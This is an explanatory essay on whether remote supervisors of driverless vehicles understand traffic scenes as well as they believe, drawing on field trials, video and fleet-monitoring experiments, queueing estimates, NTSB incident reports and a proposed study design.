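In *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004) used field trials of a semi-autonomous vehicle in arid and wooded country to study why and how operators intervened, and to measure how long they took to understand the situation well enough to choose the right intervention.

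The operators took around 29 seconds when the vehicle reported a "plan failure", for example because the ground was too bumpy for its planned route, and 162 seconds on average when it requested help without giving a cause. Because 162 seconds is an average, some of the requests without a stated cause probably took much longer.

The operators were outside the vehicle in both cases, so distance alone can't explain the extra 133 seconds. They seem to have spent that time working out what was wrong. In Dix and colleagues' roadworks story, the alert identifies the problem (lane blocked, solid line), so the supervisor's job is more like the 29-second case.

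The vehicle was probably the US Army's Experimental Unmanned Vehicle, or XUV. Schipani's *An Evaluation of Operator Workload, During Partially-Autonomous Vehicle Operations* describes what may well be the same trials, in open country in Utah and woods in Pennsylvania, with a third set among buildings. The XUV weighed 3,500 pounds (about 1,600 kg) and carried five cameras, four of them black and white. The team loaded only the start and end points of each mission in advance, and the XUV drove itself between them unless the operator had to step in.

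The operator rode in a second vehicle and watched a screen showing a digital map, the XUV's position and speed, and messages about its condition. One such message was a request for help, sent after the XUV had backed up at least three times without finding a way past an obstacle. The operator could then open video from one of the cameras and steer around the obstacle with a joystick.

If these were the trials that Scholtz and colleagues observed, the operators' job differed from a technical supervisor's in several ways:

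| Off-road trials | Public road | Likely effect on a road supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The operator followed one vehicle and knew its mission | The supervisor may never have dealt with the vehicle before | Slower |
| The main difficulty was finding a way over rough ground | Other traffic keeps moving while the supervisor looks | Slower |
| The ground had few markings or none | Lanes, signs and traffic rules help to explain the scene | Faster |
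| The cameras were about 20 years older than today's | Several sharp colour pictures are possible | Faster |
| The operator had to find a path and drive it | The vehicle proposes a manoeuvre and carries it out | Faster |

It is hard to say which of these effects would dominate. The trials suggest that someone who first has to find out why a vehicle has stopped may need minutes, but an operating company can't use them to predict how long its own staff will take.

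A slow answer also matters less when the vehicle is standing still, as a technical supervisor's vehicle normally is before the supervisor starts to look. To show how much can happen in 162 seconds, Dix and colleagues calculate that a car travels 1.35 km in that time at 30 km/h and 5.4 km at 120 km/h, but these distances would be alarming only if the car were moving. Actual readiness depends on the time available, so a supervisor who has three minutes to spare can take three minutes and still be ready.

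Their other example, a vehicle stopped on a two-lane motorway, is more relevant. Well over 200 cars could pass it in 162 seconds, or about one every 1.6 seconds in each lane, and about 36 could pass in 29 seconds. Each of those drivers has to notice the stationary vehicle in time. On an ordinary road, people stuck behind it may lose patience and pull out, and Dix and colleagues expect this pressure to grow as more driverless vehicles arrive and wait for permission at the same spot.

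Schipani's trials also roughly tested what a direct view adds. In some runs, the driver of the operator's vehicle could see the XUV and offer directions when the operator had to intervene, while in others the XUV was out of sight. Having the XUV in view made no clear difference to how hard the operators felt they were working, either in Utah or in the Pennsylvania woods.

The job might have felt easier with a direct view if that view were very valuable. But this is only weak evidence that distance does little harm, because only two operators took part in the main trials, the direct view was the driver's rather than theirs, and feeling less strained is not the same as understanding more.

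### What do people take in from a driving video?

Mutzenich's experiments are closer to public-road conditions, though they used recorded video instead of live vehicles. In the first, Mutzenich and colleagues asked ten drivers open questions because prepared questions reveal only what the researcher thought to ask about. For example, a person may know that it is raining but get no credit for it if nobody asks about the weather.

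The researchers filmed a 32-minute drive that started in Egham, near London, and cut the footage into eight clips of motorways, main roads, country roads and residential streets. Participants watched the clips on their own computers at 811 by 456 pixels, less than a fifth of the pixels in full HD, so a distant car would have been hard to make out.

In a trial run with ten other people, participants were unsure what to say, and some of their remarks had little to do with driving, so the researchers added an example to the main experiment. This sensible change made the questions a bit less open, because an example also shows people what sort of thing to mention. They also removed the sound because some participants might not have been able to hear it, although the trial run had suggested that road noise helps people judge speed.

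The results gave Mutzenich a list of what people notice, but not a score for how much they understood. For her thesis, she developed a scored test for driving videos. Writing the questions was difficult. A question that nearly everyone or nearly no one gets right can't separate people with good awareness from people with poor awareness. Some questions were also ambiguous, and others didn't fit neatly into one of Endsley's three levels.

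She then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for questions on which people tend to do well or badly together. If people who can place the cars around them also tend to know which lane they are in, those two questions may depend on the same underlying ability. The analysis produced four groups of questions:

| Group | An example from the closed lane |
|---|---|
| Spatial and environmental awareness | How far does the barrier run? |
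| Anticipatory hazards | Might someone step out from behind it? |
| Dynamic driving actions | Does the car need to move over or stop? |
| Other road users | Is anything coming the other way? |

(The examples are invented.) The groups don't correspond to perceiving, understanding and projecting. A supervisor could be good at predicting what a pedestrian will do but poor at judging where the lane goes, and a single "prediction" score would hide the difference.

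In Mutzenich's experiment with 16 videos, people's awareness was worse with a rear view. Divided attention may explain this, but the layout may also have contributed. In the earlier study, where she and her colleagues had expected a rear view to help, they showed it as an inset in the top left corner, roughly where a British driver would see the mirror, and it covered part of the road ahead. If the later videos used the same layout, people may have done worse partly because they could see less of the front view. In that case, putting the rear view on a separate screen might do less harm.

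In another experiment, people watched 360-degree driving videos in a headset or on a screen and chose between possible responses. They chose faster and more accurately with the headset. The gain in accuracy suggests that they weren't faster just because they were less careful. Their eye movements also differed between the two displays in some parts of the videos.

Both groups were equally far from the road, so any disadvantage the screen users had compared with the headset users was not an unavoidable result of distance. The headset may have helped because people could look around by turning their heads, as they would in a car. But headsets can cause nausea, as Dix and colleagues mention, and a person on an eight-hour shift may feel differently about wearing one than a volunteer does.

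These experiments compare different kinds of remote viewing, and none includes a person in the vehicle. They can show that a rear view makes a difference, but not how far a remote viewer falls short of a driver. Adding that comparison would be fairly easy. While filming a drive, researchers could stop the car at certain points, cover the windows, and ask a passenger the same questions they later ask people watching the video. The passenger and the viewers would then have seen the same stretch of road for the same length of time, and neither would have had to drive.

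### Is the car waiting or stuck?

A supervisor may first have to decide whether there is a problem. Driverless cars stop for traffic lights, queues and passengers, and most of these stops end without help.

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) tested how people tell whether a vehicle is stuck. Twenty-four participants monitored simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles for 15 minutes each. A 50-inch screen showed the view ahead from every vehicle. When participants thought a vehicle was stuck, they assigned it to another operator, who would in theory have taken over.

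The vehicles stopped for about 20 seconds on average. Some of the longer stops, which averaged about 51 seconds, were meant to prompt participants to step in. In some of these the vehicle requested help, and in others it sat at a green light, was blocked at a junction, or stopped for no reason. Each vehicle produced such a case about once every ten minutes, which works out to one every 200 seconds with three vehicles and one every 67 seconds with nine. A larger fleet also meant a smaller picture of each vehicle.

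Besides the video, participants saw a timer showing how long each vehicle had been stationary, a short message such as "Stopped In Congestion", and a coloured border. The border was green while the vehicle was moving and usually turned amber after it had been stationary for ten seconds. Red meant the vehicle might be unable to continue.

The messages had the strongest effect. Participants helped 92% of the time when the message was a request for help, and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it wasn't. Relying on the messages is efficient if they describe the vehicle's condition correctly, but supervisors are also there for the cases in which they don't.

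Bogg and Birrell's 94% could include many such cases, because it doesn't separate problems that the vehicle failed to report from stops that needed no help. For example, if ten of 100 stops without a request for help were real problems and participants left 94 of the vehicles alone, they would step in only six times. They would miss at least four of the ten problems even if every intervention were correct, and they could miss all ten.

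Bogg and Birrell tested what happened when the amber border failed to appear. In each trial, one vehicle's final stop lasted well over ten seconds, but its border didn't change colour. Without the alert, participants intervened more often, both when the vehicle needed help and when it didn't. The researchers had expected them to overlook more problems.

The amber border meant that the vehicle had stopped but would probably move off again by itself, so it may have reassured people. Bogg and Birrell write that the alert gave the "illusion" that the vehicle was aware of its situation. But a ten-second timer triggered the border, so it appeared whether the vehicle was in a queue or had broken down. Participants who saw amber were therefore less likely to help a vehicle that was stuck.

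The result may have other causes. Participants had learned to expect the alert, so its absence may have looked like a fault. The one without an alert was also always the vehicle's last stop in the trial, and people may have become more ready to step in as the trial went on.

People also became more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still. Across the stops, length and the chance of an intervention had a correlation of 0.83. If this calculation included the vehicles that needed help, some of the correlation was built into the experiment, because those stops were longer by design. But even among the stops that needed no help, those that prompted an intervention were longer on average:

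| Reason for stopping | Share of unnecessary interventions | Average length of stop |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers getting in or out | 53.7% | 45.2 seconds |
| Traffic lights | 22.4% | 21.0 seconds |
| Congestion | 17.4% | 21.7 seconds |
| Pedestrians on the road | 6.4% | 12.3 seconds |

These are shares of the mistakes, so they also depend on how often each kind of stop occurred. Still, the participants' comments suggest why passenger stops caused trouble. The camera faced the road, so it couldn't show whether anyone was still getting in. As the seconds passed with no new information, one participant began to suspect that the stop was a malfunction.

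Bogg and Birrell attribute this partly to a general preference for acting over waiting. That may be true, but the participants were also reasoning sensibly from poor information, since a long stop is more likely to be a breakdown than a short one. They could have avoided many of the mistakes if they had received a message that the last passenger was still loading a suitcase.

The worst outcome of an unnecessary intervention here was that another operator took a look, but in a real control room, this would take that operator's time away from a vehicle that needed it.

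### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, participants only found the problems, and somebody else would have solved them. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar division of work in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*. A fleet manager watches many vehicles and passes on requests, while a remote operator deals with one vehicle at a time. In a small fleet, one person could do both jobs.

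Dix and colleagues argue that building situation awareness of one vehicle takes up attention that a person needs for the others. They cite a study of search-and-rescue robots in which operators spent 30% of their time solely on gaining or keeping situation awareness. Wolf and colleagues note that a fleet manager could in principle order a vehicle to stop immediately, but they are unsure whether someone watching the whole fleet would know enough about any one vehicle to make that decision.

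Estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle depend heavily on how often the vehicles need help. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz (2004) concluded from the times in the off-road trials that one operator could feasibly control two of the robots. These robots needed help often. In the Pennsylvania woods, Schipani counted 177 interventions in 181 missions of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 metres, or about one per mission. If the three lengths were equally common, an average mission would take about six and a half minutes at the lower speed limit of 3 metres per second, not counting stops.

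For comparison, a supervisor of 20 road vehicles that each request help once every two hours on average would get ten requests an hour. If each request took 90 seconds to handle, the supervisor would be busy 25% of the time. A company might conclude that the supervisor could easily take on more vehicles.

But requests don't arrive at convenient intervals, and a vehicle has to wait if the supervisor is busy with another. If requests arrive at random and the handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few very long ones), the average wait is

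wait = handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share).

With 90 seconds per request, this gives 90 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75, which is 30 seconds. The wait grows much faster than the handling time:

| Average time per request | Supervisor is busy | Average wait before the supervisor starts | Requests that wait over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 25% | 30 seconds | 9% |
| 150 seconds | 42% | 107 seconds | 26% |
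| 223 seconds | 62% | 363 seconds | 50% |

All these numbers are illustrative, but the last row shows how the off-road times could affect a fleet. Suppose the supervisor spends 29 of the original 90 seconds understanding the scene and the other 61 deciding and acting. If none of the vehicles can report why it has stopped, and understanding the scene takes 162 seconds instead, each request takes 223 seconds. The supervisor still has some free time, but the average vehicle waits six minutes before anyone looks at it.

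Even 90 seconds may be optimistic. Wolf and colleagues list many tasks that a remote operator may have besides watching the road, such as talking to passengers, a police officer or the fire service. They also expect the operator to keep monitoring a vehicle that temporarily leaves the conditions it was designed for, for example by crossing a solid line. At the closed lane, the supervisor would therefore have to monitor the car until it was back on its own side of the road.

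Assuming that requests arrive at random also understates the wait when several arrive close together. If five driverless cars reach the same roadworks within a minute and each takes the supervisor 90 seconds, the fifth waits about six minutes. This can happen even though the supervisor is idle for three-quarters of an average hour. A network fault could stop even more vehicles at once. But a supervisor who has just worked out the roadworks for the first car should be quicker with the next four.

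If two supervisors take requests from a common pool of 40 vehicles, each is as busy as before, but the average wait falls from 30 seconds to six. When requests take 150 seconds, it falls from 107 seconds to about 32. But sharing vehicles makes a supervisor less likely to know the next one that comes up, which could slow their understanding of the scene.

Waiting for requests may also make supervisors less able to handle them. Dix and colleagues cite Young and Stanton's theory that people's capacity for attention shrinks when they have too little to do, which makes a sudden demand harder to meet than if they had already been working. They expect supervisors to alternate between boredom and periods when several vehicles need help at once. Driverless vehicles will probably also run at night, and shift workers make more mistakes when they are tired.

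Schipani's operators experienced such peaks. On a scale from 0 to 10, their workload averaged about 2 while the XUV drove by itself and 6.6 when they had to intervene. The second figure may be a bit high, because if an operator didn't answer the experimenter while steering, the experimenter assumed overload and recorded a 10. But operators who didn't have time to answer probably did have a high workload.

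These delays could also affect accuracy. A supervisor who can see three other vehicles waiting has a reason to approve the first manoeuvre quickly, before checking everything the cameras show. The average wait may then be short because the supervisor is looking less carefully. To know whether its supervisors can cope, a company would have to check their decisions as well as their speed.

Records from real services would be the best evidence of how quickly and accurately remote supervisors understand a scene. Companies including Waymo and Zoox already use remote support on public roads, but Wolf and colleagues found few sources on how they do it. A useful record of a mistake would include the pictures on the supervisor's screen, the question or proposed manoeuvre, the answer, and when each appeared. If the supervisor let a car pull out in front of a lorry, researchers could check whether the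 lorry was visible and for how long. They still couldn't tell whether the supervisor felt sure the road was clear or guessed because the queue was getting longer.

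## Is the illusion larger at a distance than at Level 3?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. No study of road vehicles appears to record confidence and accuracy for both remote supervisors and Level 3 drivers. For now, Dix and colleagues' claim about distance depends on partial evidence about remote viewers and on conflicting arguments.

### How sure are people who watch from a distance?

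One of the video experiments in Mutzenich's thesis comes closest to testing this question. She analysed the answers of 94 drivers in the UK, who each watched 16 driving videos online and answered three questions about each. After every answer, they rated their confidence from 1 ("not at all confident or guessing") to 4 ("completely confident"). About half of the answers were correct. When Mutzenich counted only correct answers given with a confidence of 3 or 4, the scores fell by more than 25%.

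So people often gave the right answer without being sure of it. This might suggest that remote viewers underrate themselves, but to know that, we would also need to know how confident they were when they were wrong. Mutzenich's score gives zero to every wrong answer, whether the person was guessing or certain. Here are two invented groups who each give 100 answers:

| Invented group | Right and confident | Right but unsure | Wrong but confident | Wrong and unsure |
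|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 35 | 15 | 5 | 45 |
| Overconfident | 35 | 15 | 40 | 10 |

Both groups would get the same score, but the overconfident group would make much worse supervisors. It is right in only 35 of the 75 cases where it feels confident, while the cautious group is right in 35 of 40.

A rating of 3 on the confidence scale might mean 60% sure to one person and 90% sure to another, so researchers can't subtract accuracy from the rating to get the size of the illusion. The participants were also ordinary drivers rather than trained supervisors.

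Training may not solve the problem, though. Mutzenich cites an experiment by Sulistyawati and colleagues in which overconfident fighter pilots performed worse on a simulated flight task and survived fewer missions. In an earlier study, the same team found that participants were more overconfident about what would happen next than about what was there or what it meant. That would be a problem at the closed lane, where the supervisor mainly has to predict whether the oncoming lane will stay empty. But fighter pilots don't supervise vehicles remotely, so these results can't show that distance makes anyone more overconfident.

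Another experiment tested people who controlled a robot remotely. *Cognitive and Behavioural Effects of Haptic Feedback for ROV Teleoperation* (2026) reports that operators found the task more frustrating with touch feedback but also seemed more confident. The researchers inferred confidence from the robot's average speed, which is a reasonable measure. But an operator may speed up because the way is clear or because they wrongly think it is, so speed alone can't show whether their confidence is justified or an illusion.

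Evidence from drones, ships or control rooms would have a similar limit. It could show that remote staff overrate themselves, but without Level 3 drivers for comparison, it couldn't show that they do so more than those drivers.

### Why might distance widen the gap?

A wall of camera views can look complete to the supervisor. It shows the front, rear and both sides of the vehicle, but the screens don't mark the areas between or beyond the views.

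Mutzenich's experiment contains a small hint of this. People understood less when she added a rear view, but they felt most present in the scene when they had the rear view and no sound, rating their presence at 21.5 out of 100, compared with 18.3 when they had sound and no rear view. A fuller display may make people feel closer to the scene while they take in less of it. But feeling present isn't the same as feeling ready, and the difference is only about three points. The two conditions also differed in sound, and Mutzenich suspects that some people misread the scale.

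The form of the question may also matter. A supervisor who has to describe a scene soon discovers what they don't know, but they can answer a yes-or-no question without noticing the gaps. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. The bus was picking up children on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

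The prompt combines two questions, one about the type of vehicle and one about its signals, so a "No" doesn't show which part the assistant was denying. It also doesn't show whether the assistant was certain or guessing. Four other cars had already passed the bus by then, which may have made it seem that the signals were off. At the closed lane, the cars crossing the solid line could mislead a supervisor in the same way.

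The account doesn't include what the assistant could see or how sure they were, so this was a wrong answer but not necessarily an overconfident one. Distance may not explain it either, since five drivers at the scene passed the bus too. (Some of them may have seen the signals and ignored them.)

Supervisors may also trust their driving experience where it no longer applies. The draft regulation that Dix and colleagues discuss required a technical supervisor to hold a driving licence for the class of vehicle, and Mutzenich expects companies to hire experienced drivers. These drivers have judged thousands of gaps in traffic and may feel just as sure judging one on a screen. But they learned to judge gaps using cues that a screen leaves out, so the illusion grows if their confidence stays the same.

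Finally, supervisors may seldom learn how their decisions turned out. If 98 of every 100 proposed manoeuvres are safe, a supervisor who approves them all after a quick glance will be right 98 times. The two bad approvals may end with nothing worse than an oncoming driver braking hard, and the supervisor won't see that if they have already moved on to the next vehicle. A Level 3 driver who pulls out too soon is still in the car, so they can notice the other driver braking or sounding the horn.

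### Why might distance narrow it?

A person who suddenly has to deal with an unfamiliar street may know that they don't understand it yet. In early field trials that Mutzenich cites, when a vehicle had a problem, operators first looked around with its cameras, even though the automatic panning took 18 seconds. This suggests they knew that they lacked information.

The presence ratings in Mutzenich's experiment fit this too. The averages were all below 22 out of 100, so her viewers hardly felt they were in the scene. Someone who feels far away may give less weight to what they see.

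A Level 3 driver has more reason to feel informed. She is sitting behind the wheel, perhaps on a road she drives every day, and has glanced up from her film a few times. When she looks up properly, she immediately has a sharp, wide view. She could easily mistake that view for an understanding of the traffic, although Lu's participants had to watch for many seconds to work out which cars were faster or slower. The view through the windscreen may therefore make her feel more ready than it actually makes her.

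Supervisors are also at work, where their employer can train them, inspect their decisions and dismiss them. They may check more carefully than a private driver who wants to get back to a film. But the fighter pilots were also professionals, so being a professional may not be enough to prevent the illusion.

Whether the illusion is larger at a distance probably depends on when researchers measure it. Before an alert, the Level 3 driver could have the larger illusion, because the driver already has a vague impression of the road while the remote supervisor has no scene to be overconfident about. A few seconds after the pictures appear, the supervisor could have the larger one, because they may have stopped noticing what is missing from the pictures.

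### Level, location and prior involvement

Even if researchers found that technical supervisors had a larger illusion than Level 3 drivers, they couldn't conclude that distance was the cause, because the two jobs also differ in the level of automation and in how much of the trip the person has followed.

The level of automation affects both the task and which scenes people have to deal with. Dix and colleagues refer to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the idea that engineers automate what they can and leave people the tasks that are too complex to automate. A supervisor therefore sees mostly scenes that the software could not handle.

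Hard scenes could widen the gap between confidence and accuracy even for someone sitting in the driver's seat. Suppose she is 80% confident on easy scenes and gets 70% of the questions right. On hard scenes her confidence drops to 70% and her accuracy to 40%, so her illusion grows from 0.1 to 0.3.

Classing people as inside or outside the vehicle is too simple. Shi and colleagues point out that the SAE International standard allows a "remote driver" to be inside the vehicle, provided that they aren't in the driver's seat and don't use the built-in controls. The draft regulation in Dix and colleagues' article let a person steer a stranded vehicle from outside if they stood within six metres of it. That person can hear the traffic and walk around the obstacle. They don't have to rely on cameras, a network and screens, which are the source of the losses that Dix and colleagues worry about.

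Prior involvement covers both how long a person has followed the trip and whether they were driving or only watching. Research on the second part is inconsistent. Mutzenich cites a study by Gugerty in which people remembered hazards better when they controlled the car than when they were passengers. But Mackenzie and Harris found that people detected hazards more slowly while driving than while watching a video, perhaps because driving takes up attention. It is therefore unclear whether watching makes a person more or less ready, let alone how ready it makes them feel.

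### An unready supervisor behind the wheel

Being in the vehicle doesn't guarantee readiness. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's automated driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with a safety driver in the driver's seat. NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera:

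| Time before impact | What the car's system did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Drove at about 45 mph (72 km/h) | Looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | Detected the woman, but classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determined that a collision was imminent, but by design did not brake hard | Kept looking down |
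| About 1 second | Left the response to the safety driver | Looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | Was still travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Began to steer left |

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the woman or at least lessen the impact. It called the long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people monitor a system less because it usually works. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars and for rarely checking the recordings of the remaining operator.

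For about five seconds, the safety driver's actual readiness was close to zero. She was inside the vehicle, so distance doesn't explain this. The crash also weakens the argument that professionals take more care, because she was at work and the NTSB ruled out inexperience, tiredness and poor knowledge of the system as factors.

However, the case shows inattention and doesn't measure belief, because cameras can record where a person is looking but not how much she thinks she would notice. She may have felt sure that she would notice anything important. She may equally have known that she wouldn't, and thought that a hazard was unlikely or that the car would deal with it. Or perhaps she didn't think about her readiness at all. Unlike a Level 3 driver, she was also supposed to watch the road throughout.

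### Does a larger illusion do more harm?

Even if the illusion is larger for a remote supervisor than for a Level 3 driver, it may be less dangerous. A Level 3 driver may have about 10 seconds to take over a car that is still moving. If she believes she can understand the traffic in 8 seconds but needs 15, she may have to act before she is ready. A Level 4 vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help, so the same mistake by a supervisor will mostly just delay the passengers.

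This is a good reply to the worry that supervisors are slow, but a less convincing one to the worry that they are overconfident, because extra time only helps people who use it. Unlike the Level 3 driver, who runs out of time, a supervisor can have three minutes available and still stop looking too soon. If he needs 40 seconds to check the oncoming lane but feels certain after ten, he will approve the manoeuvre 30 seconds too early.

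The reply also depends on the vehicle being able to stop somewhere safe. Dix and colleagues note that once a car has entered the narrow passage through the roadworks, stopping there doesn't solve the problem. Another Waymo case shows that a vehicle may need a person's help soon after it stops. The NTSB reports that a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a student pedestrian, braked and stopped in its traffic lane. It stayed there until a remote assistant, who had called the emergency services, directed it to the kerb.

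Stopping was clearly right, and the student, who had minor injuries, had already walked to the side of the road. But whoever moves a car after a collision has to know where the injured person is, and traffic coming up behind gives them a reason to hurry. A supervisor who overestimates how much the cameras show could move the car into that person and injure them seriously.

A car may also fail to stop because its software doesn't recognise that anything is wrong. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo found a software issue that contributed to incidents in which its cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then carried on. If the software wrongly classifies the way ahead as clear, nothing triggers a minimal risk condition or a call for help. The supervisor's opinion of their own readiness then makes little difference, because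 they receive no request. The more dangerous mistake would be for a company or lawmaker to assume that the supervisor would have stepped in.

In a wrong approval, the car does everything right until a person sets it moving again. In Austin, the car had stopped in front of the school bus and would have stayed there without the assistant's "No". German law requires the vehicle to check a manoeuvre again before carrying it out, which should catch some mistakes, such as when the assistant misses an oncoming car that the vehicle's sensors can detect. But if the software requested help because it couldn't determine whether the bus's signals were on, the vehicle can't check the answer with the same sensors and software.

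The supervisor's own illusion matters more in the wrong approval than in the other two failures. An awkward stop is a problem even with a well-calibrated supervisor, and an unrecognised fault may never reach a supervisor.

### How could researchers test the claim?

An experiment would need to vary location and prior viewing separately. Four groups would be enough:

| | Watched the last five minutes of the trip | Read on a tablet for those five minutes |
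|---|---|---|
| In the vehicle | A passenger with a clear view | A passenger behind covered windows |
| At a remote desk | A viewer who follows the live cameras | A viewer whose screens stay blank until the alert |

A hired driver would take passengers along a route and stop at a staged obstruction. Each passenger would have a partner at a remote desk who saw live pictures from the car, so that both faced the same traffic. Both would decide whether the car may pull out, which would remove the difference in the level of automation. The researchers would assign people at random, so that the cautious or experienced ones didn't all end up at desks. Since the participants' answers wouldn't control the car, their mistakes couldn't hurt anyone.

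Mutzenich has already shown how to find suitable scenes. To compare headsets with screens, she used 60 videos, shot from a stationary car, of situations where an automated vehicle would probably need help. Participants chose whether the vehicle should go left, right, forward or back.

Each trial could run like this:

1. Before the scene appears, the researchers ask how many of ten questions about it the participant expects to answer correctly after a ten-second look.
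2. They uncover the windows or switch on the screens for ten seconds, then hide the scene again.
3. The participant chooses "go", "wait" or "can't tell", and gives their confidence in that choice as a percentage.
4. The participant answers the ten questions and gives a percentage for each answer.

The prediction measures felt readiness before the scene appears, and the average confidence in the answers measures it afterwards, so each trial gives two illusion scores. These scores could differ a lot, especially for the remote viewers.

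As an example, suppose the researchers found these average illusions:

| Invented results | Watched the trip | Did not watch |
|---|---|---|
| In the vehicle | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| At a remote desk | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Distance adds 0.05 in both columns, and missing the trip adds 0.15 in both rows. Missing the trip therefore accounts for three-quarters of the 0.20 difference between the attentive passenger and the remote viewer who had just received an alert. Someone who compared only those two might attribute the whole difference to distance.

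If illusion scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, which is only a guess, the experiment would need 18 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of distance of 0.1 at the usual 5% significance threshold. It would need about 71 per group to have the same chance of detecting whether distance increases the illusion by 0.1 more in people who missed the trip than in those who watched it. The second test needs more people because it compares two differences, each with its own margin of error.

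A passenger behind covered windows would still feel the car brake and hear horns. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since a Level 3 driver absorbed in a film would too, while a remote supervisor loses these cues. A bigger concern is that asking people how confident they are may make them more careful. The researchers could check this by leaving out the confidence questions for some participants and comparing their decisions with everyone else's.

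In another round, participants could look for as long as they liked. If remote viewers stopped looking while their accuracy was still low, that would be evidence that overconfident supervisors waste the time they have when the vehicle is stationary.

The researchers could also secretly degrade the camera images. Jernberg and Andersson used a similar method in experiments with two simulators and a remotely operated vehicle. Participants drove the same course with different delays, mostly without being told, and then tried to recall the order of the delays. In the new experiment, one camera might freeze or lose detail. If a supervisor's accuracy fell but their confidence didn't, their illusion would have grown.

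A real Level 3 takeover would be harder to include because a mistake in a moving car could cause a crash, so a simulator would be safer. One person could sit in a simulated car with a full view of the road, and another at a desk with only the camera pictures. Both would get the same takeover request, the same ten seconds and the same steering wheel.

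## What makes supervisors readier or better at judging their readiness?

A camera with a clear view past the van in front would let the supervisor at the closed lane see more of the oncoming traffic. A grey patch on the screen over the stretch that no camera covers would not show them any more of the traffic, but it would remind them that they can't see that stretch. If the road crew put up temporary traffic lights, the supervisor would hardly need to judge the oncoming traffic.

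The camera makes supervisors readier, the grey patch corrects how ready they feel, and the traffic lights reduce how ready they need to be. Researchers have mostly tested ways to make supervisors readier. Some of these could also make people feel readier than they are, so it matters what a company measures when it tests them.

### Showing more of the scene

In Mutzenich's experiments, adding a rear view made people's awareness worse, while a headset helped them choose faster and more accurately than a screen did. The arrangement of the information may therefore matter as much as the amount. Shi and colleagues mention that software in the vehicle can stitch several camera views into one. With a single wide picture, the supervisor doesn't have to work out how the views on separate screens fit together.

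Dix and colleagues expect virtual and augmented reality to help supervisors put themselves in the vehicle's situation, but conclude that too little research exists to say what these displays must be able to do. They also note that richer displays need more data, which makes delay harder to avoid.

Sound is cheaper to add. A microphone can pick up a siren from behind a building, though the case for adding one still rests mostly on common sense. A loudspeaker might help more. Wolf and colleagues want control-room staff to be able to talk with people around the vehicle, including police officers and other road users. At the closed lane, the supervisor could then ask a worker by the barrier whether anything is coming. Dix and colleagues think a supervisor's job is harder than an air traffic controller's partly because the supervisor has no human partner at the scene. The worker could take that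 role, though the supervisor would then be relying on a stranger's judgement.

A replay could show the supervisor some of the journey they missed. If the car stored the last 22 seconds of its approach, the supervisor could watch them at double speed in 11 seconds. Seeing the lane-closure sign and the cars ahead moving over would help them tell roadworks from an ordinary traffic jam. A recording made while the car was stopped could also show how traffic in the two directions takes turns, which the supervisor in Dix and colleagues' story could not have known.

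No published study seems to have tested replays with road supervisors. Lu's participants placed cars more accurately when they watched for longer, which is encouraging, but their clips ended at the moment they had to reconstruct, whereas a replay ends in the past. While the supervisor watches those 11 seconds, an oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 153 metres. The supervisor would therefore have to check the live view last, and the screen would have to make the replay very hard to confuse with the live view.

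Another approach is to direct people's eyes to what matters. Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions*, tested this for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. Twelve people, with an average age of 26, took over from Level 3 automation in a driving simulator. In two of the three conditions, a red box appeared around the side mirror for four seconds when another vehicle was about to enter the car's blind spot. The box flashed five times a second in one of these conditions and stayed lit in the other. The third condition had no box.

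Drivers who saw the flashing box were less likely to collide with a second hazard during the takeover. This is plausible, because a driver who has just looked up is usually busy with the first hazard. But 12 people are too few to show how large the benefit is, and collisions don't measure how ready the drivers felt.

The idea has since spread to control rooms. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Schrank and others on an augmented display meant to help remote assistants perceive road users in bad weather. Such a display can highlight only what the software has detected. If it draws boxes around three cars and misses a cyclist, the supervisor may assume the boxes cover everything. The amber border in Bogg and Birrell's experiment may have reassured people similarly.

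### Rest, boredom and routine

A good display is little help to a supervisor who has stopped paying attention. The DVR explains that people perform best at a medium level of activation, and that monitoring a system that nearly always works is monotonous and tiring. It adds that training can improve sustained attention only slightly. So a company can't rely on training to keep its supervisors alert for a whole shift.

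In rail and air transport, operators train people on each type of system, install technical backups and limit how long a person may monitor. British air traffic controllers normally work for no more than two hours before taking a break of at least 30 minutes. Control rooms for vehicles could adopt a similar limit, but a rule for busy controllers might not suit someone who has waited half an hour for a request. Dix and colleagues' concern about underload suggests that such a person may need more to do.

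Rest won't prevent every lapse either. The DVR describes a master's thesis by Harkin at TU Dresden in which an automated car stopped correctly at stop signs several times and then made a mistake. Even drivers with no other task noticed the mistake late. They had apparently come to expect the car to stop, and a rested supervisor who has approved 50 safe manoeuvres in a row could develop the same expectation.

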